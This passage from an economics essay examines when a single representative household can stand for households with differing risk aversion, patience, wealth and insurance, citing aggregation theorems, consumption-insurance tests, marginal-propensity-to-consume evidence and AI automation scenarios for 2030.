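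In Gorman's case, total demand doesn't depend on who has the income, but here it may, because U is built from the weights, as Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) note in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, call the agreement about probabilities crucial for reading U as the utility function of one person facing risk. People disagree widely about how likely AI is to transform the economy, so this assumption is less plausible for AI than for, say, the weather.

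### Mixed attitudes to risk

When tastes differ, the representative's γ depends on how households share gains and losses. If total consumption rises by one unit, the planner gives more of it to households whose marginal utility falls slowly. Each household's share of the extra unit is proportional to its tolerance for fluctuations, −u′(c)/u″(c), which is c/γ for CRRA utility. The group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. Robert Wilson proved both results in 1968 for a syndicate, a group that shares the proceeds of a risky venture.

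If the representative's own tolerance is C/γ, then C/γ = c_1/γ_1 + … + c_n/γ_n. Dividing by C and writing s_i for household i's share of total consumption gives

1/γ = s_1/γ_1 + … + s_n/γ_n.

The representative's γ is thus the harmonic mean of the members' values, weighted by consumption. Suppose people with γ = 1 account for half of all consumption and people with γ = 4 for the other half. Then 1/γ = 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the representative's γ is 1.6, well below the simple average of 2.5. The group with γ = 1 takes 80% of any gain or loss, which is why its γ counts for more. If that group has 90% of consumption, the representative's γ is only 1.08.

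A technology that makes risk-tolerant people richer therefore changes the representative agent's risk aversion, even though no individual's has changed. An estimate of γ = 1.6 from before an AI boom could be wrong afterwards for this reason alone.

Growth can have the same effect even when insurance is complete and the weights never change. Suppose total consumption in the 50/50 economy rises ninefold, from 100 to 900. The planner's condition requires that if the cautious group's consumption is multiplied by some factor, the bold group's is multiplied by that factor to the fourth power. The cautious group's consumption therefore doubles from 50 to 100, while the bold group's rises sixteenfold from 50 to 800, and the representative's γ falls from 1.6 to about 1.09. Hara and Kuzmics prove that when members have different constant values of γ, the representative's γ always falls as total consumption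 rises and approaches the lowest value in the group. The least risk-averse members' share of consumption approaches 100%. Veronesi (2019), in *Heterogeneous Households under Uncertainty*, similarly finds that households with high risk tolerance hold a growing share of wealth as the economy expands.

The values 1 and 4 probably exaggerate the problem. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) estimated preferences from the wealth and investments of a large panel of Swedish households. Risk aversion had a mean of 7.57 and a standard deviation of only 1.06. If half of consumption belonged to people one standard deviation below that mean and half to people one above it, the harmonic mean would be about 7.4. If all consumption moved to the less risk-averse half, it would fall to about 6.5. The paper's model separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to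 timing, so these numbers don't exactly match the γ of CRRA utility, but they suggest a modest shift. The rate of impatience varied far more, with a mean of 5.21% a year, a median of 3.15% and a standard deviation of 6.96%.

### Mixed patience

Now let two households have log utility and equal planner weights, with rates of impatience of 1% and 5%. The planner values utility t years ahead at the average of their two discount factors:

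½ (1/1.01^t + 1/1.05^t).

Over the first year, the average discount factor implies a rate of just under 3%. Over fifty years, the two factors are 0.608 and 0.087. Their average is 0.348, and a single household would need a constant rate of about 2.1% to match it. A modeller who used 3% throughout would get 0.228 and undervalue a benefit fifty years away by about a third.

The rate falls because the impatient household sells claims on future consumption to the patient one to consume more early on. After fifty years, the patient household consumes seven times as much as the impatient one. A project that pays off at that point mostly benefits the patient household, so that household's lower rate gets most of the weight in the group's rate. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove more generally that a group's rate of impatience is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their tolerance for fluctuations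 in consumption. They also prove that this average declines with the horizon whenever tolerance rises with consumption, as it does under CRRA utility.

They also show that wealth can make a group more patient. In their example, one household has log utility and a 5% rate, and another has γ = 10 and a 20% rate. When total consumption is higher, the group's rate is lower at every horizon, because the first household takes most of the extra consumption. If patient people also tend to be less risk-averse, a growing economy would gradually become more patient, and estimates from past data would understate its patience.

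A group that averages its members' discount factors can reverse its choice even though no member does. Suppose both households could have 100 units of utility in year 50 or 102 units in year 51. The patient household always prefers to wait, and the impatient one always prefers the 100. Today, the group's discount rate between those two years is about 1.5%, so the group prefers to wait for the extra 2%. When year 50 arrives and the group averages again with equal weights, its rate for the coming year is back near 3%, so it takes the 100.

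Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if members discount at different constant rates and share at least some consumption, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be time-inconsistent or follow one member's preferences alone. They also ran experiments in which subjects chose payments for other people with different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects favoured the earlier payment when it was immediate but the later one when both were delayed, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

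But the theorem assumes that the group evaluates the future the same way at every date. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) points out that the inconsistency disappears if the weights shift towards patient members over time. In the example, the weights would have to shift to about seven to one by year 50, and the group would then still choose to wait. Complete markets produce this shift automatically, because the impatient household has already sold most of its claims on year 50 and cannot get them back by asking for equal weight. The inconsistency is therefore a problem for a government that counts citizens equally each time it decides, and much less of one for a fully insured market, although a constant ρ is incorrect in both cases.

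### The theorem on non-existence

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv ask when one household can stand for a mixed population and keep the same type of utility function. Let V(x; a) be the utility of consuming x for someone with taste parameter a, which might be γ or a discount factor. If a fraction λ_i of the population has taste a_i and consumes x_i, their rule is

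λ_1V(x_1; a_1) + … + λ_nV(x_n; a_n) = V(λ_1x_1 + … + λ_nx_n; ā).

The left side is average utility, and the right side is the utility that a representative with taste ā would get from average consumption. The two sides must be equal for every way of dividing consumption among the population, including divisions no planner would choose.

They prove that this is possible only if V(x; a) = cx + h(a), where c is the same for everyone. Utility must be linear in consumption, so that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. This excludes every CRRA function with γ above zero. For example, suppose two households have identical log utility. If each consumes 50, average utility is log 50. If one consumes 90 and the other 10, average utility falls to log 30, but average consumption is still 50, so the representative agent's utility is unchanged.

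Their condition is weaker when everyone consumes the same thing, such as a public good. V must then have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), which still excludes a population whose members have different values of γ. Averaging their utilities gives a function whose curvature changes with x, so no single γ describes it. But an average of concave functions is concave, so a representative exists if the modeller requires only a concave utility, not a familiar formula.

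None of this contradicts Constantinides. The function U(C) has to match the population only when consumption is divided as the planner would divide it, and it need not have the same formula as anyone's utility. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its result. The theorem does rule out treating a single CRRA household's utility as the average welfare of people who differ. A modeller may not need the equation to hold for every possible division of consumption, but the division is one of the things automation is most likely to change.

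### Whether consumption follows wages

Under full insurance, λ_i u_i′(c_i) is equal across households. If they also have the same γ and patience, each household consumes a fixed share of total consumption, even when its own wage changes. Economists can test this. When pay falls in one occupation and rises in another, consumption in both should grow at the same rate, because households whose pay rose make payments to the others under contracts signed earlier.

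Attanasio and Davis (1996), in *Relative Wage Movements and the Distribution of Consumption*, tested this on the United States in the 1980s, when pay diverged sharply between education groups. Few surveys recorded both wages and spending for the same households over several years, so the two economists combined separate surveys and tracked the averages of groups defined by year of birth and education, a method called a synthetic panel. A group might be men born in the same years whose education ended with high school, with new members of the group interviewed in each survey. Averaging also removes much of the individual luck and measurement error. They then tested whether slow, lasting changes in a group's pre-tax hourly wage came with changes in its consumption.

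Shifts in relative wages between groups had large effects on their consumption. Attanasio and Davis call this a "spectacular failure" of consumption insurance between groups. Anyone could observe that the wages of less educated men were falling behind, so Attanasio and Davis argue that the usual explanation for missing insurance, that an insurer can't tell bad luck from low effort, doesn't account for their result. They estimate that, with γ = 2, full insurance against these group-level changes would have been worth as much as giving everyone 2.7% more consumption. That gain is moderate, but the welfare loss from uninsured differences grows roughly with the square of their size, so wage shifts twice as large, passed on to consumption to the same degree, would have caused a loss of about 11%.

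Other American data give a less extreme picture of insurance in general. *Partial Insurance Information and Consumption Dynamics* combines a panel survey of incomes with separate surveys of spending. It rejects complete markets but finds evidence of some insurance beyond what households achieve by saving, with more against temporary changes in income than against lasting ones. When automation makes a skill obsolete, the resulting change in income is a lasting one.

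Studies of job loss, which can follow individual households, point the same way:

- In Norway, Fagereng, Onshuus and Torstensen (2023), in *The Consumption Expenditure Response to Unemployment*, found that consumption fell by between a third and a half of the loss in after-tax income. The fall was smaller for households with ready savings.
- In France, Bonnet, Le Grand and colleagues (2024), in *The consumption response to unemployment*, used bank records and found that spending cuts covered only 5% of the lost income one month after the job loss but 46% after six months. Most of the rest came out of savings.
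- In Canada, *The Long-Run Cost of Job Loss as Measured by Consumption Changes* compares permanently laid-off workers with workers on temporary layoff who knew when they would return, and who were therefore close to fully insured by their employers. Permanent layoffs cost between 4% and 10% of consumption on average.

With full insurance, these falls would be close to zero, except for spending that people need only when they work, such as commuting. The French figures also show the limits of savings as a substitute for insurance. A household can use its savings to keep up its spending for a few months after a loss, but it becomes poorer each month, whereas an insured household would not. Savings that last half a year give little protection to someone whose trade has disappeared.

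Missing insurance is only part of the explanation. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, found that spending drops sharply when American unemployment benefits run out, even though recipients can predict the date. Forward-looking households would have saved for it by cutting back earlier. They conclude that models with short-sighted or present-biased households fit the data better than models with rational households that cannot borrow. So even a model with many households and incomplete markets could describe people's reactions to automation poorly if it assumes that everyone plans perfectly.

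### Insuring a career against automation

In principle, automation is a good risk to insure. It raises some people's income and lowers others', but usually raises the total, so those who gain could afford to pay those who lose. Insurance can weaken workers' incentive to work hard, but insurers could avoid this by tying payments to the average wage in an occupation, which no single worker can influence.

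In practice, most workers probably could not have arranged this insurance. They would have had to buy it before the risk became apparent, and many chose their careers as teenagers. An insurer would have to stay solvent for decades and pay many claims at once. Insured workers would have less reason to retrain, and workers who already suspected their jobs were in danger would be the most eager to buy.

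A worker could instead buy shares in the firms that stand to gain. Suppose automation would cut a worker's pay by $20,000 a year for twenty years and triple the price of AI shares. Ignoring interest, the worker needs a gain of $400,000 to break even, which means owning $200,000 of those shares beforehand. Few people at the start of a career have that much or could borrow it. The worker would also lose heavily if AI fell short of expectations. Wealthy people can hedge this way, but they tend to depend less on wages.

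Without such contracts, an unexpected wave of automation changes the planner weights. The market outcome afterward is the one a planner would choose with higher weights on owners of capital and lower weights on displaced workers, so the old U(C) no longer applies. Missing insurance also gives people a reason to save as a precaution, which affects interest rates. It can also strengthen the case for slowing or taxing automation.

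Defenders of the one-household model can point to insurance beyond formal contracts. Families share income, taxes fall when earnings fall, and governments pay benefits. But the amount of protection varies. In Britain, the research institute IFS studied more than 10,000 job losses between 2018 and 2023. People who claimed unemployment benefits had been earning around £1,800 a month after tax, and their benefits rose by around £600 a month, leaving two thirds of the lost earnings uncovered.

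Partners insure each other less than one might hope. Mai (2026), using American records of mass layoffs from 2000 to 2022, finds that when one spouse loses a job, the other's work changes little on average. Younger spouses with children do earn more after their partner's job loss, but young women without children often work less, especially when both partners are in the same industry. AI may put both incomes at risk together when a couple shares a line of work.

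The test by Attanasio and Davis already allows for informal insurance. They compared pre-tax wages with household consumption, which reflects family support, taxes and benefits, and found that consumption still followed wages. Public insurance could do more than it did in the 1980s, and a government can compensate people afterwards for a risk they had no chance to insure. But it would need to tax the gains where they arise, because a system financed mainly from wages would lose revenue just as claims increased. A model with complete markets assumes full compensation whatever the government decides.

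## When a single household is a good enough approximation

Real households can't fully insure their incomes, and they don't all spend an extra dollar in the same way, so one household can't represent them exactly, but the error may be too small to matter. Economists speak of approximate aggregation when total saving in an economy of unequal, imperfectly insured households depends almost entirely on their average wealth rather than its distribution. The best-known example, in Krusell and Smith's *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), reassured many economists that a representative household was good enough for studying booms and recessions.

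### Krusell and Smith's economy

A very large number of households have the same log utility and the same patience, with a β of 0.99 per quarter. The economy alternates between good times and bad times, each lasting two years on average. In good times, productivity is 1% above normal and 4% of households are out of work. In bad times, productivity is 1% below normal and 10% are out of work. Households cannot borrow or buy insurance against unemployment. They can protect themselves only by saving, which here means owning capital, and they run down their savings when they lose their jobs.

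To decide how much to save, a household has to predict wages and interest rates, which in principle depend on the whole distribution of wealth. That is far too complicated to put into a forecast. Krusell and Smith instead supposed that households look only at average capital K and predict next quarter's figure K′ with the rule

log K′ = a + b log K,

using one pair of numbers for good times and another for bad. The two economists worked out how households would behave if they believed a particular rule, simulated the economy, and fitted a new rule to the simulated capital stock. They repeated this until the fitted rule was the same as the one the households were using. For good times it came out as log K′ = 0.095 + 0.962 log K.

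The rule fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999998. A high R² is weaker evidence than usual here, because capital changes slowly and each forecast starts from the true current figure, so errors cannot build up. But Krusell and Smith also checked forecasts 25 years ahead, and those errors were tiny too. A household would have gained almost nothing by studying the whole distribution.

The totals were also close to those of an economy with full insurance, which behaves like one household. Average capital was 11.61 without insurance and 11.54 with it, a 0.6% difference that arose because uninsured households saved more as a precaution against unemployment. Investment was about equally volatile in the two economies, and the correlation between consumption and output was 0.70 without insurance and 0.69 with it. When Krusell and Smith raised γ from 1 to 5, the gap in average capital widened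 to nearly 7%, but fluctuations in the two economies remained similar.

### Why the distribution hardly matters in this economy

For most households, the capital they keep for next quarter is an almost linear function of the capital they have now, with nearly the same slope for employed and unemployed people. Moving capital between two such households leaves total saving almost unchanged, for the same reason as in Gorman's exact case. Preston and Roca showed analytically that saving is close to linear in a household's own capital.

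The line relating a household's saving to its wealth bends only near zero wealth. A household with almost no savings that has just lost its job will spend most of any money it gets. But such households own so little that they have little effect on total capital. Suppose they own 2% of all capital, a recession takes away a tenth of that, and they would have saved 30 cents less of each dollar than other people. The error in predicted capital is then 2% × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06%.

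The result therefore depends on poor households having little effect on the total the economist cares about. That is reasonable for the capital stock but not for consumption, because people without savings still spend their wages. Krusell and Smith found signs of this when they made wealth in their model more unequal. In their basic economy, the richest 1% owned only 3% of wealth, compared with about 30% in the United States. Letting patience differ slightly between households, with β ranging from about 0.986 to 0.993, raised that share to 24%. Average capital still predicted future capital very well, but the correlation between consumption and output rose from 0.70 to about 0.83, because more people now had few savings and cut their spending when their income fell.

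A single household with a fixed utility function is less reliable for predicting employment than for predicting capital. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* models an economy with incomplete markets in which people cannot vary their hours smoothly. A single household could reproduce that economy's employment, consumption and wages only if its utility were unstable or had the wrong curvature.

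### How much of an extra dollar people spend

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of extra income that a household spends soon after receiving it. A household with log utility and a yearly β of 0.96 would spend only $40 of an unexpected $1,000 in the first year. Commonly used macroeconomic models imply an MPC of 0.02 to 0.05 (Carroll, Slacalek and Tokuoka 2013), but real households spend several times as much, and much sooner.

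Some of the best evidence comes from 2008, when the American government sent $100 billion in tax rebates to about 130 million tax filers. The last two digits of a person's Social Security number determined when the money arrived, so economists can compare people who had just received it with otherwise similar people who were still waiting. Most researchers sorted households in advance by income, age or wealth and estimated an MPC for each group. Lewis, Melcangi and Pilossoph (2025), in *Latent Heterogeneity in the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, used a statistical method that groups households by how their spending responded. They found three groups:

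| Share of households | Spending per dollar of rebate, within a quarter |
|---|---|
| 30% | $0.04 |
| 48% | $0.23 |
| 23% | $1.33 |

Lewis and colleagues estimate an average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.42 across the groups, but the same data give 0.24 when they assume that all households respond alike. The group with the highest MPC accounts for nearly three quarters of the 0.42. Its MPC is 1.33, which is possible because a household can spend more than its rebate if it puts the money towards something bigger, such as a car. That estimate has a standard error of 0.47, so the average is quite uncertain, though there is less doubt that households differ widely.

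Income, home ownership, education, age and the other traits in the survey explain at most 8% of the differences between households in marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of extra income that a household spends. People with higher incomes also tended to have higher MPCs, which contradicts the usual view that poor people spend extra money and rich people save it. However, the rebates shrank for single people earning above $75,000 and couples earning above $150,000, so we can learn little from the data about the very rich, who own much of the capital.

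An experiment supports the same conclusion. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five Facts about MPCs*, gave money to randomly chosen people, who spent 23% of a cash-like transfer within a month. When the money came on a card whose balance expired after three weeks, recipients spent 61%. A textbook household would treat the two alike, since it could use the card for its ordinary shopping and save the cash it would otherwise have spent. Even people with plenty of savings had high MPCs, so a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation.

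The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) also changes with economic conditions. *Marginal Propensity to Consume in Recessions* (Sokolova, 2022) collected 1,244 estimates from 40 studies and found that the quarterly MPC rises by 4 to 5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the unemployment rate. Equitable Growth's *Consumers initially spend less than a third of their stimulus checks* reports that Sokolova's average estimate for a $1,200 payment is 0.29 over three months.

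### When the capital stock is right and spending is wrong

*Requiem for the Representative Consumer?* (Carroll, 2000) contrasts two bodies of work that seemed to disagree. Researchers who started with individual behaviour and added it up concluded that uninsured risk and differences between people can change behaviour profoundly. Others, such as Krusell and Smith, started with a representative consumer, added risk, and concluded that precautionary saving matters little for the total capital stock.

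Both groups can be right because they looked at different things. Spending rises steeply with wealth among people who have little and slowly among people who have a lot. Suppose one household has $1 million and would spend 4% of a windfall, while another has nothing and would spend half. If each receives $1,000, together they spend $540. A representative household with their average wealth of $500,000 would also spend about 4%, or $80 of the combined $2,000. Because the first household owns almost all the capital, a model with only the representative household would get the capital stock nearly right but underestimate spending by a factor of almost seven. Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017) built a model with realistic differences in wealth and obtained a high marginal propensity to consume for this reason. They also found that total spending can respond very differently to the same overall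 shock depending on whether it falls on the rich or the poor, or on people with or without jobs.

Carroll recounts in *Representing Consumption and Saving without a Representative Consumer* that before the 2008 financial crisis, many economists saw nothing to worry about in the rising ratio of household debt to income. Total assets had grown by more than total debt, so the representative consumer's finances looked healthy. These economists were mistaken, because households with large debts can't pay them with other households' assets.

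### The same total response for different reasons

Interest rates provide a more detailed test. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, ask why consumption rises when a central bank cuts its rate. They use New Keynesian models, in which prices adjust slowly, so spending largely determines output in the short run. The direct effect of a rate cut is that people save less or borrow more, even if their incomes stay the same. The indirect effects arise when this extra spending leads firms to hire more workers and pay more in wages, and those workers spend more.

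With one household, the direct effect accounts for nearly all of the consumption response to a rate cut. The household's consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/γ, which is the Ramsey rule rearranged. If consumption eventually returns to its old level, it must rise today by the sum of future cuts in r, divided by γ. Suppose the central bank cuts the quarterly rate by 0.25 percentage points and the cut fades at a rate of 0.5 per quarter. The cuts add up to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 points, so with γ = 1 consumption rises by 0.5%. The household's MPC is only ρ, which Kaplan and colleagues set at 0.5% per quarter, so it spends little of the temporary extra income. The direct share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or 99%.

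Now suppose that 30% of households spend all their income every quarter, which is roughly the share of American households with almost no liquid savings. These households don't respond to interest rates. The other 70% raise their consumption by 0.5%, which adds 0.35% to total consumption. This spending becomes income, and the first group receives and spends 30% of it, which creates further income. The increases add up to 0.35%/(1 − 0.3) = 0.5%. This is the same total response as with one household, although the direct effect of interest rates now accounts for about 70% of it.

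Werning (2016), in *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand*, considers households that face uninsurable income risk and, in his simplest case, cannot borrow or hold assets. He shows that if their risk is the same in booms and recessions, total consumption has the same relationship to interest rates as it would with a representative household, though that household's discount factor may have to change over time. An economist who only wants to know how much consumption will rise can then use one household, even though the model's explanation for the rise is wrong.

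But the conditions are narrow. Kaplan and colleagues point out that, in a spender-and-saver model where workers choose their hours, the match is exact only if people will supply any amount of extra labour for a tiny rise in wages. The match can also fail if the model includes investment, or if the government passes on its savings from lower interest payments to people who spend them.

Their full model also violates this condition. Households face unpredictable earnings and can hold wealth in a liquid account with a low return or in assets such as houses or shares, which earn more but are costly to sell. About 20% of households therefore have illiquid assets but no ready money, and another 10% have no wealth of either kind. On average, households in the model spend 16% of a $500 payment within a quarter.

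| Model | Consumption response to a given rate cut | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| One household | 2.0 | 99% |
| 70% savers, 30% spenders | 2.0 | 69% |
| Full model of Kaplan and colleagues | 2.9 | 19% |

The response in the full model is almost 50% larger than with one household, and about four fifths of it comes through wages and government transfers. The rest is the direct share, which stays between 15% and 22% under different assumptions about prices, labour supply and profits. The size of the response varies more because it depends on who receives firms' profits, a question that doesn't arise with one household. In the main version, firms reinvest about a third of their profits on behalf of their owners and pay out the rest. If they reinvest everything, the response falls to 2.1, and if they reinvest only a tenth, it rises to 6.5.

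### Automation with workers who own no shares

Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, makes a similar comparison in a model where firms choose how much to automate. Production follows the task model, with the tasks ordered so that people's advantage over machines increases from one to the next. Firms use machines up to the task A* at which the two cost the same:

r_K = w/e^(μA*), hence A* = log(w/r_K)/μ,

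where w is the wage, r_K is the cost of renting machines and μ measures how quickly people's advantage increases. Ferlaino sets μ to 1, so if wages fall by 0.1% relative to the cost of machines, workers take over about 0.1% of all tasks.

He then raises the quarterly interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in two versions of this economy. One has a single household that works and owns everything. The other has two groups. Capitalists, 20% of the population, own all the machines and firms and do no work. The other 80% live on wages and can borrow or save in bonds. A fixed transfer makes the two groups' consumption equal in normal times, so any difference in the results comes from who bears a fall in profits, not from workers being poorer to begin with.

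Higher interest rates reduce spending, and profits fall. The single household loses these profits as well as some of its wages. Because it feels poorer, it is willing to work for less. It also benefits from the cheaper labour because it owns the firms. Firms replace machines with workers. Output per worker drops and stays low, so firms need more workers to meet demand as it recovers. Employment soon rises above normal while output is still depressed.

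In the version with two groups, workers have no profits to lose. They borrow to keep up their consumption and demand higher wages than the single household would accept. Labour therefore costs firms more, so they bring back fewer workers and the employment boom disappears. Employment falls less at first but stays below normal throughout the recovery. Ferlaino concludes that the boom is an artefact of assuming one household.

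The movements on his graphs are small. Output falls by no more than 3.5% in either version, employment stays between 1% below and 0.4% above normal, and the automation rate falls by at most 0.16%. Output and inflation barely differ between the two versions, so an economist interested only in those could use the single household. But employment moves in different directions during the recovery, which matters a lot to anyone asking whether machines replace workers.

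This explains the missing boom better than the smaller initial fall in employment. If firms in the two-group version replace fewer machines with workers, we would expect them to employ fewer people from the start. The division between the groups is also extreme, since many real workers own some shares through their pensions and many owners work. A more realistic economy would probably lie between the two versions.

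### From recessions to large-scale automation

All these tests use ordinary business cycles, after which the economy returns to where it was. In Krusell and Smith's model, unemployment moves between 4% and 10%, but the labour share is always 64% because their production function fixes it. We therefore can't use their result to judge whether a single household would still be a good enough approximation if automation took the labour share from 60% to 30%.

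A single household can approximate the behaviour of total capital as long as the people who own most of the wealth all save about the same fraction of an extra dollar. This was still true when Krusell and Smith made wealth very unequal in their model, so it could remain true if automation concentrated ownership further. But the numbers in the rule their households use to forecast capital come from a long simulation with one unchanging technology. A falling labour share would change those numbers, and households would have no experience to learn the new ones from.

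A single household is a weaker approximation for consumption than for capital. People without ready money hold 4.4% of American household wealth but account for 25% of consumption, according to figures that Kaplan and colleagues cite. Workers who lose their jobs to machines and use up their savings would join this group, so the approximation could become worse for consumption while remaining decent for capital.

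The MPC estimates come from small, one-off payments, but even a textbook household responds to a permanent pay cut by lowering its spending by about the full amount. So we can't predict the effect of a lasting shift from wages to profits by multiplying the shift by the MPCs from the 2008 rebates. We'd need to know how much of a lasting gain the owners eventually spend. The estimates are more useful for the months after a layoff or for a temporary government payment.

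Werning's result would probably fail during the transition. It requires income risk to stay the same while the economy changes, and workers who fear for their jobs face more of it. In the usual models, these workers save more as a precaution, so the economy looks like one household that has become more patient. But Liberty Street Economics (2025) reports that in the New York Fed's survey of consumers, people who feel more uncertain have higher MPCs, which standard incomplete-markets models have trouble explaining. Either way, a β or an MPC estimated in calmer times would no longer fit.

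Ferlaino's mechanism works because the people who make wage demands don't receive the profits, so it also applies to large or permanent shocks. If automation raises the share of income that goes to profits, the household in a single-household model becomes richer and may choose to work less or ask for higher pay. Most actual workers, however, receive none of the gain and have more reason to accept whatever work they can get.

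## Whether the representative household's gain is anyone's gain

A representative household can match a group's purchases exactly, at every price and income, and still prefer situation A when every member prefers situation B. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984. Kirman, who retells it, concludes that economists cannot legitimately infer society's preferences from the representative's. He says papers that do so are easy to find, but he doesn't name any.

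### How the representative can disagree with everyone

In Jerison's example, two people each receive a fixed share of total income. Their tastes are close to Cobb-Douglas, so each spends a roughly constant fraction of income on each good. Situations A and B differ in prices and total income. The representative household, whose choices equal the sum of theirs, prefers A even though both people prefer B.

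This can happen because an economist has to work out the representative's preferences from the group's purchases. If a price rises slightly, the representative needs extra income equal to the price rise times the quantity bought, as in the bread example. For a large price rise, the economist adds up many small steps. The quantity at each step is what people would buy if their combined income were just enough to compensate the representative for the rise so far. A real person's compensation adds up in the same way, except that the person's income at each step keeps their own utility constant. People may buy different amounts in the two calculations, and then the representative's compensation differs from the sum of theirs.

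*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997) gives an example in which the representative household gains while everyone it represents loses. Two people have incomes of 1 each, and the price of one good doubles from 1 to 2. Each person would need an income of 1.75 to be as well off as before. At a price of 1.5, one needs about 1.387 and the other 1.375, so if both receive 1.38, the first is slightly worse off than at the start. Jerison gives both people tastes that make them buy much less of the good whenever they fall below their starting utility. Average purchases therefore drop, the representative seems to need less compensation for the next price increase, and the lower income reduces both people's utility further. When the price reaches 2, the representative needs an income of only 1.12 to be as well off as before. With incomes of 1.5 at the new prices, the representative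 would be better off than before the price rise and both people would be worse off.

The example depends on unusual tastes. Jerison (2006), a later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, finds that contradictions this large require a Giffen good, one that the representative buys more of when its price rises. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative agree with the two people.

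Contradictions are also small in the kind of model economists use to study growth. Lucas had calculated that a representative household would give up 42% of its initial consumption to have its consumption grow at 6% a year instead of 3%. Contradictions can't explain such a strong preference for growth, because the largest one Jerison found for a change of that size was under 3.4%. Models of AI often compare growth paths that differ by at least this much, and I see no sign in his results that outright contradiction is their main problem.

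With one consumption good and one year, the representative household can't gain unless at least one real person does. It prefers more total consumption, and if the total rises, at least one person must be consuming more. Jerison proves a version for many goods. If the representative household could have afforded the total purchases made in another situation but chose differently, at least one real person also prefers the situation it chose. A guarantee about one person is weak when automation might send most of the extra income to a few owners.

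### When the welfare reading is valid

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, considered when a community can have preferences like a person's. Pierre Lemieux, an economist, explains the two cases in which it can. In the first, Lemieux writes, everyone has the same homothetic tastes. In the second, the government continually redistributes income to maximise a social welfare function, a formula F that turns everybody's utility into one number. If v_i(p, m_i) is the utility person i can reach at prices p with income m_i, the representative's utility is

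V(p, M) = the largest value of F(v_1(p, m_1), …, v_n(p, m_n)) such that m_1 + … + m_n = M.

The representative household's utility, V, rises only when the highest achievable social welfare rises, so its gain is society's gain by construction. For example, suppose two households have log utility, and automation would leave them consuming 108 and 2 before any transfers. A government that weights their utilities equally transfers 53 from the first to the second, so each consumes 55. If each consumed 50 before automation, both households' consumption rises by 10%, as does the representative's.

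Here F stays fixed and the government changes the distribution, whereas in the full-insurance model an economist chooses the planner's weights to fit whatever distribution the market produces. Lemieux stresses that the transfers must be lump-sum, meaning that nobody can change what they pay or receive by working less. *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand* (Varian, 1981) finds that total demand also looks like one consumer's under certain conditions when the government uses ordinary tools such as sales and income taxes, so long as it continually maximises the same welfare function.

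The converse does not hold. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, proves that total demand may look like a single consumer's even when the distribution of income is not optimal for any social welfare function. A representative-agent model's good fit to spending data is therefore no evidence that a government is sharing the gains.

The other, weaker valid reading is that, under Gorman's condition, a rise in the representative's utility means the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests of this kind in 1939. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could pay the losers enough to accept it, and passes Hicks's if the losers couldn't pay the winners enough to give it up. Tibor Scitovsky soon showed that a change and its later reversal can both pass Kaldor's test, because the value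 of a collection of goods depends on prices, and prices depend on who has the income. Under Gorman's condition, prices don't depend on who has the income, so this can't happen.

None of these tests requires anyone to pay compensation. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* argues that economists set too easy a goal when they say only that progress can make everybody better off, and that they must also say how. It argues that without complete insurance bought in advance, making everyone better off generally requires redistribution.

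### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for comparing the representative household's gain with other people's. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its task model divides workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. The second is everyone else, including builders and drivers. In the model, AI affects only the first group's tasks.

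Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can help with or take over, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it lowers their cost. It also specifies how often AI replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks appear for people. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over half of the tasks that workers did before it arrived, and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so it is involved in 30% of the work. Where people use it, AI more than doubles productivity and replaces the worker nine times out of ten. It creates no new tasks.

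Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage. Cognitive wages also fall slowly, so firms lay off people they might have kept at lower pay. The results for the start of 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
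| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

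The model leaves out advances in robotics, catastrophic risks, and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs. It also has no utility function. The supply of capital rises with its return, and households don't decide how much to save. The model therefore predicts incomes, but working out how much better off people are requires adding a welfare measure.

### The equally distributed equivalent

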